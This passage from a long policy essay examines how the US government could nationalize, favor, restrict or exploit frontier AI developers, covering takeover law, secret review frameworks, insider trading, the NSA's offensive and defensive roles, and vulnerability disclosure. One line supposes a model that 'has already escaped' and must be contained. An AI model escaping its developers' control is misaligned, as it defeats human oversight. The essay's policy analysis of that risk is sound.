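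Porcaro also acknowledges that seizing only the control shares would be legally novel and that a court might be skeptical. Shareholders could cite *Youngstown* to challenge the president's authority, and engineers might leave. Anthropic could perhaps amend its charter so that the two shares lose their special rights if a government takes them.

Sanders's plan might not require the government to pay compensation, because the Takings Clause does not normally apply to taxes. Opponents would probably argue that a tax of half a company's shares is in effect a taking. They could also argue that it is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

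### What privileged information would add

Officials could plan any of these takeovers from public information. Porcaro worked from Anthropic's public filing, and Trump publicly pressured Intel's chief executive. Privileged information would mainly help officials decide when to act and then carry out the takeover.

Timing matters because models quickly become outdated. jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier AI lab, imagines the government forcing a developer to hand over an existing system and expects that system to fall behind the best commercial ones within three months. Officials who acted too early would face this problem, but if they waited until a decisive new capability was public, the developer might already have used it or sold access to it. Testers who see unreleased models could tell officials when such a capability was close.

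Officials would also have to know which researchers have the most valuable knowledge. In one scenario in *Soft Nationalization*, the government places permanent liaisons inside AI labs to identify these researchers, so that it can restrict where they work and travel. If the liaisons had entered the labs as safety inspectors, identifying researchers for this purpose would be a misuse of their access unless a law authorized the new task.

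Reports on weights and computing clusters, like those that President Biden's revoked order required, can help a government prevent foreign theft. They would also help it seize a model before the developer could delete it or move it abroad. Officials might not have to enter the developer's offices, since many developers rent computing power from cloud companies. These companies may already tell the government about the models they host. The Cairo Review cites public reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to the security problem behind the June directive.

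A government that knew about an unreleased model could also pay less for the company. Suppose the market values a developer at $100 billion, and testers learn that its next model will raise this to $150 billion. If the government took the company before the launch, it could offer $100 billion and save $50 billion. The developer's executives would know about the model and could try to prove its value in court, but most shareholders would not know that the offer was too low. Officials could also lower the price by restricting a release before they took the company. When courts set compensation, they disregard losses caused by the planned taking, but a developer would struggle to prove that an earlier security order had been part of the plan.

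On the other hand, keeping the government ignorant could make a takeover more likely. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington toward one, including a major training run or jump in capability that officials learn about too late. The others are a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Testing can also mislead officials who want to take over the best lab. According to jhallard, a lab's future success depends on things that governments struggle to observe, such as how quickly its researchers turn ideas into the next model. Officials can more easily see benchmark scores and compliance records.

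### Trade secrets as property

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) gives developers some constitutional protection for secrets they share with a regulator. Monsanto had to submit health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell its pesticides. The law let the agency use those data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of the data to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them or uses them to help a competitor.

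Monsanto's claim for each set of data depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted it. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. Monsanto had relied on that promise, so breaking it could be a taking. From October 1978, the law specified in advance how the EPA could use and disclose companies' data. A company that submitted data on those terms, in return for permission to sell its product, had no claim. Monsanto also had no claim for data submitted before the 1972 guarantee.

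The wording of AI testing agreements could therefore decide whether a developer has a claim. If an agency promises to keep test results confidential and use them only for security testing, the developer is in a similar position to Monsanto in the mid-1970s. If the agency warns that other agencies may reuse the results, the developer is in Monsanto's weaker position after 1978. The framework under Executive Order 14409 is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which position developers are in. Developers that volunteer for testing can also argue that, unlike Monsanto, they received no license in return. That argument would be weaker if developers had to accept testing to win government contracts.

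Even with a strong claim, a developer would probably get money rather than an order stopping the government. The Court refused to block the EPA's disclosures because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterward. The decision concerned disclosure to outsiders and use that helped competitors, so an agency that kept a developer's secrets to itself and used them to plan a takeover might not have taken any trade secret.

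### Whether the know-how would leave with the staff

Many people doubt that a takeover would work, because a government could not make researchers do their best work after seizing a company's computers. jhallard argues that frontier progress depends on unwritten knowledge and on a few people who are often rich enough to resign. California does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so people who resign there can join a competitor immediately. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it still had not caught up with them when jhallard wrote in 2026.

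jhallard imagines a government takeover in which a few essential people resign, the company has to reorganize their teams, and the remaining employees work less hard. Investors then become nervous, customers look elsewhere, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

Employees have shown that they can resist a change of leadership. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. But Microsoft had offered them jobs, and employees of a seized company would have less bargaining power if the government had taken over several developers at once or restricted where they could work.

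The effect of losing staff depends on the government's aim. Officials could shut down a dangerous model without its researchers. To use an existing model for a few months, they would need the weights, the computers and enough engineers to keep it running. They would need the researchers' willing help for years only if they wanted to keep building the world's best models. The objection that a government would lose the researchers' know-how is therefore weakest for a short emergency seizure.

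The objection is also weakening as developers automate their work. AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research. jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research. The second would be much easier to control, because governments have long managed defense contractors and can replace or pressure a handful of executives. jhallard suggests that a government could gain control of developers by waiting for that change. But nobody yet knows whether AI can replace the most important researchers.

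### How China controls its developers

China's government has less need to seize AI companies because it can already direct them through security reviews, model registration, Communist Party channels, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". The government can also gain influence through very small stakes. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors, an arrangement similar to an American golden share.

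Chinese officials also have to worry about preserving know-how. A clumsy takeover could damage their leading developers, which depend on elite engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will try tighter licensing, mandatory government access and direct instructions before formally taking over a company. It concludes that China may be further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to controlling its developers in practice. American developers can also challenge their government in court, as Anthropic did with some success, whereas Chinese courts are subordinate to the Communist Party.

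The American and Chinese governments may also misread each other. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let private values override national security. American analysts often treat Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. Both views give officials a reason to tighten control at home.

### When a takeover would be justified

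Some takeovers would be justified. In another of Cheng and Katzke's scenarios, set in 2035, a biotech startup's AI can design viruses that target particular ethnic groups, and more than a hundred laboratories could make them. The government buys all of the company's stock at its current value, restricts the technology and bans further private research on it. If the facts were that clear, leaving the technology in private hands would be hard to defend.

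Other arguments for nationalization do not depend on an emergency. In a *Guardian* article summarized in InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders say that the United States should consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove commercially unviable, because their labs would still be valuable to society. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) goes further and compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not be allowed to keep. Porcaro points out that AI companies themselves have warned the public for years about the danger of their work.

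Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute replies that every major technological revolution has led to calls for government control or ownership, always in the name of safety, security or jobs. That history is a good reason to distrust general arguments for nationalizing the industry, but a weaker reason against intervening when testers have found that a particular model is dangerous.

Even then, an order to take the model offline may be enough. Taking control of the company is easier to justify if the developer refuses to obey, or if its engineers have to keep working to contain a model that has already escaped. Taking over every developer would be much harder to justify, because it would create a single government AI project with dangers of its own.

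## Favoring some companies over others

A government can influence which AI companies succeed without owning any of them. Officials with privileged information about several competing developers could pass one firm's secrets to another, delay a release, choose which customers get a new model early, or invest based on what they know. Each of these could matter a great deal, because a frontier model usually stays ahead of its rivals only briefly.

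### Passing secrets to a rival

An official can help a developer's competitor without revealing a technical secret. A competitor that knows the developer's launch date can move its own announcement earlier, and test results could show it which weaknesses to target in its advertising. Training methods would be more useful because they could save months of experiments, but few officials see them. Testers who spend a year evaluating unreleased models and then join a rival developer also bring what they learned with them.

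Gold Eagle, the government clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched on 14 July 2026, could also give some companies an advantage over others. Stanciuc's *Gold Eagle* (2026) notes that the government did not name the infrastructure companies taking part. If the clearinghouse shares findings before a vendor has fixed its product, a participating company could learn about a flaw in a competitor's software.

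Leaks of this kind leave little evidence. Under the administration's review framework, agencies would have to keep detailed logs of who uses an unreleased model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The logs could narrow the list of suspects after a leak, but they would not record what an evaluator told a friend. A rival's sudden change of plan is also weak evidence of a leak, since developers often have similar ideas and react to rumors.

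The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. But in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue under the act. A developer can ask a court to review an agency's formal decision to release the developer's data, but if an official leaks it privately, the developer depends on the Justice Department to prosecute another government employee.

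### Timing a release

To hurt a developer by delaying its launch, officials need to know its launch plans and roughly when its rivals will launch. Suppose the best model normally keeps its lead for eight weeks. A two-week hold would cut that lead by a quarter if rivals kept to their schedules. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, describes competition between labs as "constant leapfrogging". If he is right, even a short hold could decide which company has the best model on sale.

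The best-documented delay involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the launch, but did not expect the government to approve each customer. Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios, and two days later OpenAI released it to about 20 companies. Most customers waited another 13 days, until the general release on 9 July (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

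An investigator could look for deliberate delays by comparing when each developer submitted a model, what the tests found and when officials had no further objections. One suspicious hold would prove little, because a real security review also takes time, but a pattern across several launches might be stronger evidence. The public sees only the release dates, so it can't look for such a pattern. It also lost a source of comparison in June. According to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told the Commerce Department's testing center to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the new executive order.

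### Choosing who gets a model early

A bank with early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair its systems before criminals get the same tool. It also gets a head start on building products with the model. To use early access as a favor, an official has to know that a valuable model is coming and have some influence over who gets it early.

Anthropic itself chose who would get access to its Mythos model when it announced the model in April 2026. About 50 organizations received access through a program called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and the NSA. Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 more. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Wall Street Journal first reported the objection, and an anonymous official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

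White House officials gave security as one reason for opposing wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies without hindering the government's own use of Mythos, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic denied this, saying that "compute is not a constraint", in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The worry about capacity concerned the government's interests as a customer rather than public safety. If the worry was real, the government could have bought guaranteed capacity instead of opposing access for other customers.

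After officials objected, Anthropic had added another 150 organizations by 2 June, more than twice as many as it had first proposed, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). It is unclear whether officials had changed their minds or Anthropic went ahead anyway.

Later that month the government had much more influence over who could use new models. After the June export-control directive took Anthropic's newest models offline, officials first let Mythos 5 return for roughly 100 approved organizations, according to Quartz. Accounts differ on the government's role in the release of GPT-5.6. Axios reports that the government approved the roughly 20 initial customers, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". A developer that only reports its customers' names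 still decides who gets access, although officials who know the names can object in private.

In July, officials appeared to be making this arrangement permanent. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying the administration was dictating which companies could use new models. One person said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of those decisions. CNBC also reported, citing one person, that future rollouts would need explicit government approval of each partner, which left the future of Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, in doubt.

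A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that engagement was voluntary and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The evidence for a formal approval rule is thin, because other outlets mostly repeated CNBC's account. But some kind of government list does seem to exist. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that by September companies were competing to join a "trusted partner" program that gave members access to models before the public, although nobody outside the administration knew how it worked.

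A list of partners leaves a better record than a private leak because somebody has to write it down. But if the list stays secret, a company that officials rejected may never learn that there was a decision to appeal.

### The unpublished review framework

The June executive order required a framework that was supposed to set the rules for early access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, briefed selected companies on 4 August and declined to publish it.

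People at the briefings told Axios that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Various officials, rather than a single office, would review the models, and companies should submit them when they are nearly ready for release. Vague criteria and shared responsibility would make unequal treatment easier to hide, because officials could justify opposite decisions about similar models and no one would be clearly accountable for them.

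Smaller developers object that the largest companies helped shape rules that the rest of the industry hasn't seen. Reports differ on who attended the August briefing. Forlini reports that "a variety of smaller companies" were there, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House generally excluded smaller and open-source firms. Semafor pointed out that a company that wasn't briefed would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

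Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, avoid a review that may slow their closed competitors. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of these developers fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reports that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. Open and closed models would then face the same review, but the secrecy would matter to many more companies.

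On 3 August five senators asked the administration to explain its standards, how a company could submit evidence or appeal, and how officials would treat developers with comparable capabilities consistently (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than 25 other groups, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Americans for Prosperity, asked President Trump to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

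### The security case for secrecy and vetting

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. If developers knew the exact threshold, they could train a model that scores just below it but is almost as dangerous as one that exceeds it. Foreign intelligence services could also learn which abilities worry the NSA and how it measures them. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that this secrecy may be partly unavoidable.

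Vetted early access also lets defenders fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. Even without favoritism, the best partners will often be large companies, because a fix by Microsoft or Apple protects a huge number of customers, while a small business can protect only itself.

Each additional partner also raises the chance that access will leak. Suppose each organization has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in during the preview, independently of the others. With 50 organizations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. With the 120 that Anthropic proposed in spring, it is about 45%. The 0.5% is made up for illustration, but leaks were a real concern. Tangermann reports in *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic* that Anthropic was already investigating possible unauthorized access to Mythos.

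The argument for vetting is weaker if attackers have an equally good model from elsewhere. Axios cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. On that evidence, restricting an American model mainly delays defenders who want to use it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, also warned that restricting access would put the US lead at risk.

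None of these arguments justifies hiding who decides, how they decide and what right of appeal exists. The executive order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepts that there may be reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". The coalition's letter makes the same distinction.

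### Favoritism and equal treatment

The strongest evidence against political favoritism is that officials restricted OpenAI's models two weeks after Anthropic's. They did so even though Altman had been talking to the White House about giving the government shares in OpenAI, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court.

| | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
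| Government action | Export-control directive on 12 June | Request to limit the launch |
| Status of the models | Already available to customers | Not yet released |
| Access during the limits | None at first; Mythos 5 for about 100 organizations from 26 June | About 20 companies |
| End of the limits | 30 June, after 18 days | 9 July, after 13 days |

Axios concluded at the time that Anthropic was "no longer being singled out". In OpenAI's own tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with an early version of Mythos while writing about a third as much text. Officials who were worried about Mythos therefore had a security reason to worry about GPT-5.6 too. Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model in July, according to Forlini.

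Officials still treated Anthropic more harshly. They used a legal order against products its customers already relied on, but only after it had declined a request to pause. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI accepted its limits because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. If so, the government treated the two companies alike partly by frightening OpenAI.

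The clearest documented preference is for American companies. Every organization that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June was from the United States, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The June directive had also cut off cyber defenders from allied countries. A national preference can be a legitimate security policy, and this one followed from the kind of order the government had used. But it also gave American firms a head start over foreign competitors.

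Favoritism among American developers is possible but unproven. To prove it, an investigator would need to show that the government treated two comparable models differently, had no good security reason to do so, and had a political or financial motive. The public does not have the test results or submission dates for xAI, Meta and other developers, or the names of companies that asked for early access and did not get it.

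Critics have mostly warned about what the system would allow. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told the Associated Press that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect either under the current rules.

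Outsiders can also find it hard to tell what a company's interests are. The complaint that led to the June directive came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to PBS News. Amazon builds models that compete with Anthropic's, but it also owns part of Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so the directive could have both helped and hurt Amazon.

### A government that owns, buys and tests

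A government that owns shares in one developer makes money when that developer beats its rivals. The federal government already collects 21% corporate tax on every developer's taxable profit, so an extra $1 billion brings in $210 million whichever developer earns it. If the government also owned 5% of OpenAI, the stake OpenAI has discussed, it would have a claim on 5% of the remaining $790 million, or about $40 million. Officials would have a financial reason to prefer that OpenAI, rather than Google or Anthropic, earned the profit.

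That difference is small compared with the federal budget, but the officials who negotiated the stake might have political reasons to want the share price to rise. If every large developer gave the government the same percentage stake, the stakes would give it little reason to favor one of those companies over another. The government would still have a reason to protect them from newcomers and from free open models, which bring it no dividends.

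An agency that both buys and tests a developer's models has a different conflict of interest. A customer wants low prices, plenty of capacity and favorable contract terms, whereas a tester is supposed to care only about what a model can do. The NSA was already using Mythos when officials opposed wider access. About a month later, the executive order gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models count as covered. An agency in that position could come to see other customers as competitors for computing power.

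A buyer that tests several companies' unreleased models also has an advantage in negotiations. If it knows that a seller's rival will have a better model in a month, it can delay signing a contract or demand a discount. That saves public money, but the rival shared its model for security testing, so using the results this way would fail the purpose test unless the agreement allowed it.

The Pentagon is in an especially awkward position because it helps set the classified benchmark, through the NSA director, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. When the order assigned that role, the Pentagon was also in court defending its attempt to exclude Anthropic from military work. A scrupulous official could keep the two jobs separate, but Anthropic would have no way to check. Even the Commerce Department's testing center has become less independent of politics, because its staff recently began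 reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Having the same agency test and use frontier models has benefits. Few people can evaluate these models, and an agency that uses them every day may notice dangers that a separate tester would miss. But combining the roles creates a conflict of interest, which is greatest when the same officials also decide which companies may sell their models, and to whom.

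### Trading on government knowledge

To profit from a coming restriction, an official needs to know only which company it will affect, roughly when, and whether investors expect it. Investors care about such decisions. After the June restrictions, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that government control over releases was "hugely bearish" for AI companies. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so an official could now use them to bet directly on its next model.

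US insider trading law covers the obvious cases. Insider trading generally means buying or selling a security based on important nonpublic information, in breach of a duty to keep that information confidential. The main ban comes from Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the ban also applies to people outside a company who misuse information entrusted to them. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that federal officials, including the president, owe this duty of confidentiality to the government and the public.

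Suppose an official learns on Monday that the Commerce Department will restrict a developer's models on Friday. Selling the developer's shares on Tuesday would be illegal, and so would buying a rival's, because the official's duty concerns the information and not a particular company. In AI, a setback for one company can benefit its rivals. The five senators noted that shares in a Chinese lab on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June directive.

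Trading leaves better evidence than the other kinds of favoritism. Brokers record the time of every order, and senior officials must report trades above $1,000 within 45 days. Investigators can compare those records with the dates of meetings and model tests. Cases where an official tips off someone else are harder, because investigators must connect the official to the trader and usually prove that the official expected some personal benefit. Giving the information to a friend or relative who trades on it can count as a personal benefit.

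Cases about leaked government plans can also fail because the plans may not legally count as property. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a federal appeals court threw out fraud convictions over leaks of Medicare's planned payment rates to a hedge fund. The court held that an agency's confidential plans for regulation were not "property" under the fraud laws prosecutors had relied on. The jury had already acquitted the defendants of the charges under Rule 10b-5. A secret plan to restrict a model resembles those payment rates, but a developer's test results may count as the developer's property.

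Insider-trading law also does not cover an official who already owns shares in a company and keeps them while slowing down its competitor. A separate statute, Section 208 of the federal criminal code, bars executive-branch employees from taking part in matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. It does not apply to the president or vice president, or cover the investments of an official's adult children. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family has invested release its own. This would not violate Section 208, although bribery law would apply if someone had paid for the decision.

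The government itself has even more freedom to trade on what it knows. The Securities Exchange Act exempts federal departments, and officials acting in the course of their duties, unless a provision specifically refers to them. If the Treasury held shares in an AI developer and sold them because secret tests had gone badly, Rule 10b-5 probably would not apply, and the investors who bought the shares would bear the loss.

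## Using AI capabilities against foreign rivals and citizens

Testers can build a copy of a hospital's network and let a model attack it to find out whether the model can break into the hospital's computers. If the model finds a new flaw in the software, every real network running that software has the flaw too. The testers then have a working attack and a model, often one without safeguards, that can carry it out. They could use both against a real target with little more than a different address and permission.

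An attack that exploits a flaw is most useful before defenders know about it, so it matters which agencies get a model first. In April 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, but CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian government networks, had no access, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had only briefed CISA on the model's capabilities. In its June 2026 order, the White House tried to help defenders catch up by telling CISA to arrange access to covered models, "where appropriate", for agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

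### The NSA's conflicting roles

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. It also protects the government's most sensitive networks and advises companies on security. The NSA (2026) announced in October that its Super Intelligence Security Center had joined other agencies in publishing advice on AI-related incidents. The June order also made the agency responsible for judging which models are dangerous enough to count as covered. Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute says "You can't decline the label" in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

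These jobs conflict because a spy benefits when a flaw stays open, while a defender benefits when the vendor fixes it. An agency that wants early access to models also has a reason to set a low threshold for which models count as covered. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted to see "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

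The main argument for giving the NSA all of these jobs is that no one else in government can do them as well. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack top models in tests. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department had reportedly disagreed about who should evaluate models (Nextgov/FCW, *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*, 2026).

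Putting a spy agency in charge makes the results harder to check. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on software flaws, points out that Britain's AI Security Institute published its finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks. The American benchmark, by contrast, is classified. VandeHei also reports, without naming sources, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

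The US National Security Agency's history gives reasons for both trust and suspicion. In the 1970s it helped strengthen the Data Encryption Standard, a national cipher, against a form of attack that academics discovered only years later. It also persuaded IBM's designers to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

### First look at code-breaking research

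In 2026 a similar conflict arose over AI research on encryption. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work and asked the companies to pause it.

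Unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and Google's since November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They also said the NSA was considering rules that would give it a first look at significant AI code-breaking findings and require security clearances for sensitive research at AI companies. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements.

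On 2 December the NSA and several technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than experts had believed. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they were restricting customers' ability to find such weaknesses. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

The NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei, which suggests that the agency took defense seriously. But a discovery can still be useful to spies after a warning. If an agency has stored encrypted messages and later breaks the old code, it can read them even after everyone has switched to a better one. Early access to the labs' findings could therefore help the NSA protect future messages and read past ones. No public evidence shows that it has used the findings to read any messages.

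Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA's offensive or defensive side is in charge, or "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots", as the security expert Christopher Soghoian put it in Wheatley (2026), *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*. Soghoian also expects foreign companies to do the research that American ones cannot. If he is right, the pause delays American defenders and gives the NSA only a brief monopoly on that research.

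### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw so that its vendor can fix it, or keep it secret for spying. "Equities" here means the agencies' competing interests. According to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, the government had used flaws offensively since at least the 1990s but had no process for weighing those interests across agencies until 2010. The White House published the current charter in November 2017.

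An agency that finds a new flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies have five working days to say whether the flaw affects their work, and those affected try to agree on what to do. If they can't, the decision goes to a vote by a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies. The board weighs how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for intelligence. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year.

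In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. A former White House official quoted in Lincoln Daily News thought it reasonable to assume that the agency had already used many of the disclosed flaws to gather intelligence. The percentage also doesn't measure how valuable or dangerous the remaining flaws were. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published stolen NSA tools, including one that exploited a Windows flaw the agency had kept secret for years. Hackers used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

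The charter doesn't mention AI, but it covers new flaws however an agency finds them. If the NSA finds one by running a developer's model, the process should apply. Still, AI exposes several weaknesses in the process.

The charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the vendor knows about it, even if there is no patch yet, so the board has no decision to make. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had patched only 75, according to *Policy Pulse*. If an agency learned of the other 455 from Anthropic, the process would apparently not stop it from exploiting them before they were patched.

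Partner agreements can also restrict what the government discloses. The June order calls for nondisclosure requirements to protect developers. But if officials treated these requirements as partner agreements, they might use them to avoid telling a vendor about a flaw in its product.

The process was also designed for far fewer flaws. Agencies disclosed 39 in 2023, according to the first official count. *Policy Pulse* says Mythos found more than 10,000 serious ones. A board can't debate thousands of flaws one by one, so it would probably need general rules, such as always disclosing flaws in medical devices.

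The process is a presidential policy rather than a statute, so a president can change it without Congress. The June order doesn't mention the process or specify how flaws that models find should reach defenders. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse could pass them on, but companies still face questions about confidentiality and legal liability when they share flaws, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, from the law firm Wiley.

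### Spying and military operations abroad

Governments routinely spy on their rivals, and US law gives the NSA that job, so using a better tool for it is not misuse in itself. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the Financial Times reported in June 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations and that the company had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency. The model could help the agency break into networks in China or Iran. The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, and Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) stresses that offensive use remained unconfirmed.

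If the report is accurate, Anthropic appears to have consented. Its policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations, and it sent staff to help. But the NSA had also received Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and fixing flaws. Using access granted only for that program to attack foreign networks would break the program's terms. According to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), it was unclear in April how the NSA was using the model, while other organizations with access mostly used it to scan their own systems.

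A developer that lets officials test a model's hacking ability has not agreed to let them hack with it. Using the test copy in an operation, even against a hostile government, would be misuse unless the developer consented or officials had separate authority, such as a covert-action order that congressional committees can review.

The advantage from early access may not last long. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model developed for open release. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it completed an attack on a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have had less success with them. A short lead would give a spy agency a reason to use a new model quickly,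 before rivals have a similar one and vendors have fixed the software flaws it could exploit.

### Leverage over allies

An ally that uses American AI to defend its power grid or hospitals depends on Washington's permission. The June 2026 directive made this dependence obvious. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's newest models without warning or contractual remedy. They conclude that the country that produces a model can withdraw access within days, even from allies.

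The cutoff is documented, but there is no public evidence that American officials have threatened to cut off an ally to win concessions on trade or defense. The June directive showed what such a threat could do, but it is weak evidence of a plan to pressure allies because it followed a security complaint.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". A state that controls the center of a network can watch what passes through it and cut others off. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks.

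AI oversight could give Washington both kinds of power. Officials who had tested a model would know how badly an ally needed it, and they might learn from the clearinghouse which unpatched products the ally used. That knowledge would help them time a threat.

The leverage has limits. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the danger as a future one, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. They advise smaller countries to negotiate access guarantees, share computing power with their neighbors and keep open models as a backup. Each time the United States cuts off access, its allies have more reason to take these steps, so it would weaken its leverage by using it often.

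### Surveillance at home

AI could make mass surveillance much cheaper because reading no longer requires people. A government that collected 50 messages a day from each of a million citizens would need 50,000 analysts to read them all, if each analyst could read 1,000 a day. If each message were 100 tokens (word fragments) long, a model would have to process 5 billion tokens a day, which would cost $1,000 at an illustrative price of $0.20 per million tokens.

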